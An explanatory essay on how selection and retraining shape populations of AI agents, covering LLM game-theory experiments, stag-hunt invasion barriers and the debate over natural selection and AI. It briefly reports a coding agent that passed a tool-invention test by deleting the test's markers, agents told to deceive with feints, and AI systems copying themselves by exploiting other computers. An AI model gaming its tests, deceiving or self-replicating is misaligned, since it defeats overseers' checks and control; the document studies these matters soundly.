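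Most of the games were social dilemmas in which defecting earns the highest payoff in a single round. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the models averaged 0.072 at the start. This fell to 0.021 as GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated with any regularity, disappeared. Cooperation increased when the rules rewarded it. The average rose from 0.587 to 0.992 when the same players met repeatedly, and from 0.801 to 0.999 when players could sign contracts that moved payoffs between them.

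Early success was a poor predictor of survival. In one run of a three-player public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff in the equal mixture but the second-lowest in the population that remained after selection. Across the three repetitions, it averaged 1.78 in the equal mixture. Full cooperation gives each player 1.5, so Qwen could earn that much only if its partners averaged less than 1.5. An agent that gains at its partners' expense does worse as selection changes who its partners are.

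Tewolde and colleagues also included a one-round stag hunt as a check. The models reached the highest average payoff, 5, when everyone hunted stag.

| Model | Payoff in the equal mixture | Payoff in the final population |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning | 4.31 | 5.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning | 3.97 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.56 | 4.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.53 | 4.41 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.42 | 4.58 |
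| GPT-4o | 3.25 | 4.04 |

Gemini scored only 12 points more over 36 plays without reasoning than with it. This is consistent with simple procedures having an advantage, but a few failed hunts could account for the gap. By the end of selection, the two versions earned the same, so selection would no longer favour either unless one was cheaper to run.

The other four models earned less than 5 against the final population, so they could not have entered it and spread. The replicator runs began with equal shares, so they do not show whether a few stag hunters could have entered a population that mostly hunted hare. Tewolde and colleagues list the payoffs of the social dilemmas but not those of the stag hunt, so it is unclear whether hunting stag was also the safer choice.

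A model that answers without written reasoning may not be a few-sample chooser either. Training may have given it a habit of hunting stag regardless of what it expects its partner to do. That habit would produce the same results here, where the models had no record of past play to respond to.

When the same players met repeatedly, the six models averaged 4.79 in the stag hunt, which is so close to the maximum that selection could hardly favor one agent over another. Any advantage of a simple procedure would have to appear in one-off meetings, or in the first few rounds between agents that do not yet trust each other.

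### Programs that a partner can read

In the theory, the few-sample chooser's advantage depends on partners knowing her type. AI agents could reveal their type by publishing the program that will choose for them. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studied games in which each player submits a program that receives the opponent's code before it acts.

Models read such code fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave them 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly about 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent of the time when meaningless strings replaced all the names in the code. The models made significantly more mistakes with programs that choose partly at random.

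In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 rewrote their programs ten times, each time after seeing the opponent's previous version. Some had instructions to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. Only the deceptive agents wrote programs that used feints, but they did not do substantially better than their opponents. The agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid, not a stag hunt.

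In a stag hunt where agents can read each other's code, a program that simply commits to stag would have an advantage. Suppose v = 5 and h = 2, and a population of best responders has settled on hare. When two of them read each other's code, each learns only that the other will do what it expects its partner to do. If a newcomer's program always hunts stag, a best responder that reads it correctly hunts stag too, so the newcomer earns 5, while the residents earn 2 from each other. The newcomer can spread as long as residents read it correctly and join it more than 40 percent of the time.

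A two-sample chooser would gain less from publishing its code than a permanent stag hunter would. Its choice depends on chance and on its belief about the partner, and models misread programs with random elements more often. Publishing code therefore favours permanent stag hunters over few-sample choosers, at least among partners who respond to what they read.

A permanent stag hunter earns nothing against partners that always hunt hare. A program could avoid this with a secret handshake, hunting stag only with exact copies of itself. But the check would fail if copying changed the program's text. In the market experiment of Pilgrim and colleagues, for example, every new agent received a rewritten prompt, so a parent and its offspring would not recognise each other.

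### A test of invasion from both sides

None of these experiments puts a rare simple agent into a stag-hunting population of reasoning agents, or the reverse. The stag hunt of Tewolde and colleagues comes closest, since it includes one model with and without reasoning and covers every pairing. It lacks a rare newcomer, a record of past play and enough repetitions, but a new experiment could include all three.

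The experimenter would use one model and vary only how it chooses. The simple agent would answer directly, and the reasoning agent would write out its reasoning first. The test with a randomizing partner, described earlier, would show which procedure each agent resembles. A scripted two-sample chooser and a scripted best responder should also play, because the theory gives their payoffs and any departure from them would reveal a problem with the set-up.

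Before each match, both agents would see a record of 20 earlier choices attributed to the partner. These records should range from no stag to all stag, because the theoretical advantage of few-sample choosers comes from pairs in which at least one agent starts out pessimistic. Each pair would then play 50 rounds. The experimenter should report the average payoff for the whole match and for the last ten rounds, since an agent that wins only in the last ten may lose too much while it waits for its partner to start choosing stag.

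These matches fill in a procedure matrix with four entries, and two comparisons between them decide the outcome.

| In a population of simple agents, who earns more? | In a population of reasoning agents, who earns more? | What selection should do |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agents | Simple agents | Simple agents take over from any starting share |
| Simple agents | Reasoning agents | Whichever type is established keeps the other out |
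| Reasoning agents | Simple agents | The two types coexist |
| Reasoning agents | Reasoning agents | Reasoning agents take over from any starting share |

When each type keeps the other out, the matrix also gives the invasion barrier. For a resident R and a mutant M, it is

[π(R | R) − π(M | R)] / [π(R | R) − π(M | R) + π(M | M) − π(R | M)].

Smaller payoff differences take more matches to detect. With v = 5 and h = 2, a best responder who enters a population of two-sample choosers should earn 0.21 less than the residents in rescaled payoffs. A hundred matches per pairing would reveal that gap, because the sampling error would be about 0.04. A two-sample chooser who enters a population of best responders should earn only 0.06 more than the residents, and detecting that difference with reasonable confidence would take about 900 matches per pairing. Three repetitions, as in *CoopEval*, could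 detect only a very large difference.

The second stage would test the prediction in a live population of 100 agents, first with 95 simple and 5 reasoning agents and then with the numbers reversed. After each generation, exact copies of higher earners would replace the lowest earners. The records that agents see would come from the population itself, so a newcomer could change what everyone expects. The matrix leaves out this effect, which could make the live result differ from the calculated one.

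Like the arithmetic market, this experiment needs a neutral condition, in which copying ignores payoffs. In that condition, 5 newcomers among 100 agents should eventually take over in 5 percent of runs, or about 10 runs in 200. Only a clearly higher or lower number when copying depends on payoffs would be evidence of selection. After testing exact copies, the experimenter could do another set of runs with the model rewriting the prompts, again with a neutral condition.

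Three variations of the experiment would show where any advantage comes from. In the first, the experimenter charges for tokens and raises the price until the outcome changes. If a simple agent wins only when tokens cost something, its advantage comes from lower costs rather than better coordination.

In the second variation, some agents would be told their partner's true type, some a false type, and some nothing. The false labels matter because models may respond to a label even when they have no reason to trust it. In a related experiment that Tewolde describes, agents generally cooperated more when told that their partner was similar to them, and a random similarity score had nearly the same effect as a meaningful one.

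The third variation changes the payoffs. Two-sample choosers should keep best responders out when v = 5 and h = 2, but not when v = 4 and h = 3. If the simple agents hold out in both games, something other than sampling must be protecting them, most likely a fixed habit of hunting stag. Adding a few scripted hare hunters would help distinguish sampling from a fixed habit, since only a two-sample chooser would switch to hare with such partners.

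## What retraining changes

In the stag-hunt models, an agent keeps its procedure for life, and the population changes only because some procedures get copied more than others. AI developers can also retrain existing agents. If they retrain them for payoff in the same game, the population changes faster but settles on the same stable procedures. Retraining matters more when it adds new procedures, changes many agents at once, or rewards something other than the game's payoff.

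### Selection, inherited learning and directed search

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways a population can adapt when its environment changes. In each generation, every individual chooses action a or action b. With probability p, only a succeeds in that generation, and otherwise only b does. Individuals who chose the successful action have m offspring, and the rest have none. The same action succeeds for everyone, so a lineage whose members all choose alike dies out the first time they choose wrong.

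If the members of a large lineage choose a with probability f, its expected log growth per generation is

log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

This is highest at f = p, when members choose a exactly as often as a succeeds. Lo and Zhao call the growth that a lineage loses by behaving differently its growth regret:

R(f) = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − f)].

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For example, if *p* rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and a lineage keeps choosing *a* 40 percent of the time, its regret is 0.081, so the lineage shrinks by about 8 percent per generation relative to one that has adjusted.

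Each of Lo and Zhao's populations starts with a few individuals who already have the new best behaviour, while the rest have the old one. Under Darwinian evolution, neither lineage changes its behaviour, and the adapted one gradually outgrows the other. Under Lamarckian evolution, the maladapted lineage also closes a fixed fraction λ of its gap to the best behaviour in each generation and passes on what it has learned.

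Agent-directed evolution adds a search before the learning. The maladapted lineage produces n variants of itself, where the agent chooses n. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, up to ρ. An evaluator keeps the best variant, which then learns as before.

Regret eventually shrinks exponentially under all three. The table gives the long-run rates, where Δ is the regret of the old behaviour in the new environment and G is the average contribution of the best variant. The last column comes from Lo and Zhao's simulations with p rising from 0.4 to 0.6, λ = 0.1, ρ = 0.5 and one individual in 10,000 adapted at the start.

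| Route | Long-run rate | Generations to cut regret to 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 2Δ | 145 |
| Lamarckian | −2 log(1 − λ) | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | −2 log(1 − λ) + 2G | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | The same, with a larger G | 3.9 |

Search always speeds up learning, but learning is faster than selection in the long run only if λ is greater than 1 − e^(−Δ), which is about 0.078 here. Slower learning can hold the population back, because it improves the maladapted lineage enough to weaken selection against it without bringing it quickly to the best behaviour.

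Darwinian evolution takes longer when the adapted lineage starts out rarer. In this example, the lineage needs about 115 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half of the population, and each tenfold reduction in its starting share adds about 28 generations. Learning avoids this delay because it does not depend on the adapted lineage spreading, and it works even if no agent is adapted at the start.

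In Lo and Zhao's model, a behaviour's success depends on the environment and not on what others choose, so the best behaviour is the same whether it is rare or common. In a stag hunt, however, rarity also affects how well a behaviour does. A lone stag hunter among hare hunters earns nothing, and learning faster would not help it because its partners would still hunt hare.

### Learning towards the wrong target

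Learning and search both need a target, and the evaluator may set the wrong one. Lo and Zhao prove that the agent then approaches the wrong behaviour just as fast as it would have approached the right one. Trying more variants only speeds up the move towards the wrong behaviour. The population can still recover if an adapted lineage survives, because selection depends on the number of offspring agents actually have, not on the evaluator's ratings.

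Recovery is slowest when the target is nearly right. If the best behaviour is 0.6 and the evaluator aims for 0.5, the maladapted lineage's regret falls from 0.081 to 0.020 and stays there. By Lo and Zhao's formulas, an adapted lineage that starts as one in 10,000 of the population then needs roughly 450 generations, instead of 115, to reach half.

Lo and Zhao give an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents modify their own code. One agent got a perfect score on a test meant to detect invented tool use by removing the markers that the test relied on.

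A developer who tests a new stag hunt agent only against copies of itself could choose the wrong target. With v = 5 and h = 2, permanent stag hunters earn 5 in such a test and permanent hare hunters earn 2. But once deployed, the stag hunter will earn nothing if everyone else is hunting hare. To find out what an agent will earn, the developer has to test it against the partners it will meet.

### The procedure matrix as a developer's choice

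Suppose a developer retrains one agent to use procedure M instead of R in a large population where nearly everyone uses R. The agent's partners will still use R, so its payoff changes from π(R | R) to π(M | R). If R is evolutionarily stable, it is a best reply to itself, meaning that π(R | R) is at least as high as π(M | R) for every M in the matrix. The developer therefore has no reason to switch.

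Partial retraining doesn't help either. An agent that uses M in a share s of its meetings earns (1 − s)π(R | R) + sπ(M | R), which is never more than it earned before.

The developer therefore retrains an agent in the same cases where the new procedure could invade by selection. For example, with v = 5 and h = 2, the developer would retrain a one-sample chooser among other one-sample choosers to be a best responder, but would not retrain a two-sample chooser among other two-sample choosers.

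Retraining changes how fast a strategy can spread. In the coordination-II game, one-sample choosers needed about 170 generations of selection to take over half of a population of best responders. Developers who knew the payoffs could all switch to one-sample choice at their next update, though the initial advantage is so small that measuring it would take many thousands of matches.

A developer with many agents may have a reason to switch them even when a developer with one agent does not. In the three-procedure example at the start, a C among Bs earns 3.5, the same as a B, so changing a single agent from B to C gains nothing. But two Cs earn 5 each when they meet. A developer who runs 10 percent of the population and changes all its agents from B to C therefore raises their average payoff from 3.5 to 3.65.

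### New options and large updates

Stability depends on which procedures are in the matrix, and retraining can add new ones. For example, an agent that always hunts stag ties with two-sample choosers if trials don't reduce the chooser's payoff, and outperforms them if they do. Selection can act on such an agent only after it appears, but a developer can search for one. If one variant in 1,000 always hunts stag, a developer who tests 1,000 variants has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one.

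An update can also change many agents at once, perhaps enough to cross the invasion barrier. In the formula given earlier, let E = π(R | R) − π(M | R), which is how much less a lone M earns than the Rs around it, and let F = π(M | M) − π(R | M), which is how much less a lone R earns than the Ms around it. If each procedure can resist invasion by a few agents using the other, E and F are both positive. When a share x of the population has switched from R to M, R still earns more than M as long as (1 − x)E > xF. This holds while x is below E/(E + F), which is R's invasion barrier.

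When both members of a mixed pair earn the same, π(R | M) equals π(M | R), so E is greater than F whenever π(R | R) is greater than π(M | M), and the barrier is above one half. In Das Bairagya and Chakraborty's model, this applies to few-sample choosers and best responders wherever each type can keep the other out, because the choosers earn more among themselves than the best responders do. With S = −0.1 and T = −0.9, for example, E is about 0.00268 and F about 0.00005, so the choosers' barrier is 98 percent.

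The barriers are much lower for agents that always do the same thing:

| Residents | Newcomers | Game | Share that must switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sample choosers | Best responders | Coordination-II, S = −0.1, T = −0.9 | 98% |
| Best responders | One-sample choosers | The same | 2% |
| Two-sample choosers | Best responders | Stag hunt, v = 5, h = 2 | No share is enough |
| Permanent stag hunters | Permanent hare hunters | Stag hunt, v = 5, h = 2 | 60% |
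| Permanent hare hunters | Permanent stag hunters | Stag hunt, v = 5, h = 2 | 40% |
| Permanent stag hunters | Permanent hare hunters | Stag hunt, v = 4, h = 3 | 25% |

Rare mutants would almost never reach 25 or 60 percent of a large population by chance, but a single provider's update could change that many agents in a day. In one of the games that Willis and colleagues simulated, 84 percent of users ended up with the same model. But a provider would need a near-monopoly to cross a barrier of 98 percent.

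A provider that trains only for its own agents' payoff has no reason to switch them from stag to hare when everyone hunts stag. With v = 5 and h = 2, the switch would lower their payoff from 5 to 2, however many agents it runs. If everyone hunts hare, switching its agents to stag changes their payoff from 2 to 5s, where s is the provider's share of the population. This is a gain if the provider runs more than 40 percent of all agents. A large provider therefore has a reason to lead a population out of hare hunting, but the developer of a single agent does not.

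A provider could still switch its agents from stag to hare by mistake, or while training them for something else. If more than 60 percent of the population then hunted hare, every other developer would do better by retraining its own agent to hunt hare too, so retraining for payoff would move the remaining stag hunters to hare instead of bringing the others back to stag.

### Training for other goals

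Training a model to write better code or please its users may also change how it plays games with others. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, most of which lasted ten rounds. The models played against scripted strategies, and 16 of them, mostly smaller ones, also played against other models.

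The table shows how often six of the smaller models cooperated, averaged over ten games, four of which are versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The last two columns give the cooperation rates in rounds just after the partner cooperated or defected.

| Model | Overall | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | 62.9% | 5.6% |
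| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 54.0% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |

Cooperation fell from one generation of OpenAI's models to the next, but rose between generations of Google's. The models' decision procedures changed too. GPT-4o Mini usually returned a partner's cooperation, while GPT-5 Mini defected almost regardless of what its partner had done. Gemini 3 Flash usually returned cooperation but almost never cooperated after a partner defected.

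Affonso's headline figure for OpenAI is a fall in cooperation from 50.3 to 1.5 percent, but it compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, which differ in both generation and size. Cooperation also fell between models with the same size label, from 50.3 to 6.3 percent for the Minis and from 15.1 to 1.5 percent for the Nanos. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time, but this rate is not directly comparable with those of the small models, because GPT-5.4 played only scripted opponents and had one trial per combination of game and opponent instead of five.

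Some updates changed the models' behaviour less than this. Anthropic's four larger models, from versions 4.5 and 4.6, all cooperated between 69.0 and 71.5 percent of the time. But at Google, the rate fell from 56.2 percent for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers therefore cannot assume that a model's successor will play the same way.

Affonso also finds that the models' coordination scores are much closer together, between 0.62 and 0.85. This does not show that stag hunting survives retraining, because the score counts how often two players make the same choice, and a pair that always hunts hare scores as well as one that always hunts stag. The score also averages six games, only two of which are stag hunts. In both, hare is risk-dominant, since a best responder would hunt stag only if it were at least two-thirds or three-quarters sure, depending on the game, that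 its partner would too.

Affonso attributes the changes in cooperation to the developers' training methods but acknowledges that comparing finished models cannot establish the cause. A model that cooperates more may still be attending to payoffs, because cooperating with a partner who would retaliate can increase a model's payoff until the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 percent of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the tenth round, when its partner could no longer retaliate, which suggests that it was not simply maximizing its payoff.

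Even an evolutionarily stable procedure can disappear if updates don't reliably preserve it. Suppose a population of two-sample choosers plays the stag hunt with v = 5 and h = 2, and each generation of updates turns some of them into best responders for reasons unrelated to payoffs. If each type's share otherwise grows in proportion to its rescaled payoff, converting 1 percent of the choosers per generation keeps best responders at about 5 percent of the population. Converting 5 percent keeps them at about 28 percent, and converting more than roughly 8.5 percent eliminates the choosers. Under weaker selection, a lower conversion rate would eliminate them.

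### The dispute over natural selection and AI

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will shape AI, with dangerous results. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich summarize and then criticize his argument. Like Vallinder and Hughes, Hendrycks argues that AI development meets the three requirements for selection, which he takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin.

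Natural selection usually produces selfish organisms, and altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as between relatives or partners who can return favours. Hendrycks expects these circumstances to be absent between humans and much more capable AIs. He also expects competition to push companies and governments to adopt the most effective agents and give them more control. He thinks those agents will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking.

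Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but argue that this doesn't make selfishness likely. Dog breeding meets the conditions too, but it has produced many obedient, gentle animals because breeders decide which dogs reproduce. AI developers likewise decide which systems to copy, modify or discard. They also plan their changes, make large changes at once and borrow from rival systems, which makes the process less like evolution in the wild. Boudry and Friederich add that a domesticated system isn't necessarily safe, since people have also bred dogs to fight.

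Boudry and Friederich do not think market competition changes this conclusion. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become safer because passengers and regulators demand it. They concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has many uses and its inner workings are obscure. They also agree with Hendrycks that if AIs "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision, natural selection could make them selfish and dangerous.

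In the stag hunt, what the selectors reward matters more than whether they are human. If thousands of developers each keep whichever agent earns its owner the most, they are all breeders, but the population stays at the same stable procedures as under blind selection. It can remain stuck hunting hare even though nobody wants that. Breeders have an advantage over blind selection only if they use their control differently, for example by rewarding joint stag hunting directly or by switching many agents together.

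In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the virus researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They think the comparison with domestic animals is too reassuring. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes their objections at length and answers them.

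One objection is that farmers select for traits such as the taste of milk, which do not affect their control over the animal, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which narrows the gap in ability that lets humans stay in control. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

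Müller and colleagues also object that no single breeder is in charge. Users and competitors can copy and modify openly available models, and a platform may select for engagement after the original developer has selected for docility. Boudry answers that selection by many breeders is still breeding, and that their different aims make it less likely that all AIs will become selfish. This reply is weaker where the breeders have the same aim, as when developers all train for their own agent's payoff in a stag hunt.

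The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues see as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that humans set the coding tests that determine which agents reproduce. The agent that removed its test's markers shows that humans can set a test without controlling the result.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that breeding can go wrong because testers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also say that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, in some cases by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They say this could lead to an ecosystem scenario, though they do not attribute it to evolution. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three researchers want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under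 complete, centralized human control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, respond that regulators first need a measurable way to tell when a system has become able to evolve.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents but denies that current AIs have the drives of evolved creatures. He argues that selection in AI development acts on parameters and training methods, not on whole systems that compete to survive. But he concedes that testers will probably see only surface traits, as dog breeders did for thousands of years before anyone understood genetics.

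That limitation matters in the stag hunt even if no AI ever becomes selfish. A two-sample chooser and a permanent stag hunter can both hunt stag in every test round, so a developer who looks only at their choices cannot tell them apart. An update could turn a two-sample chooser into a permanent stag hunter without changing any test score. The difference would appear only when hare hunters arrived and the agent failed to switch to hare.
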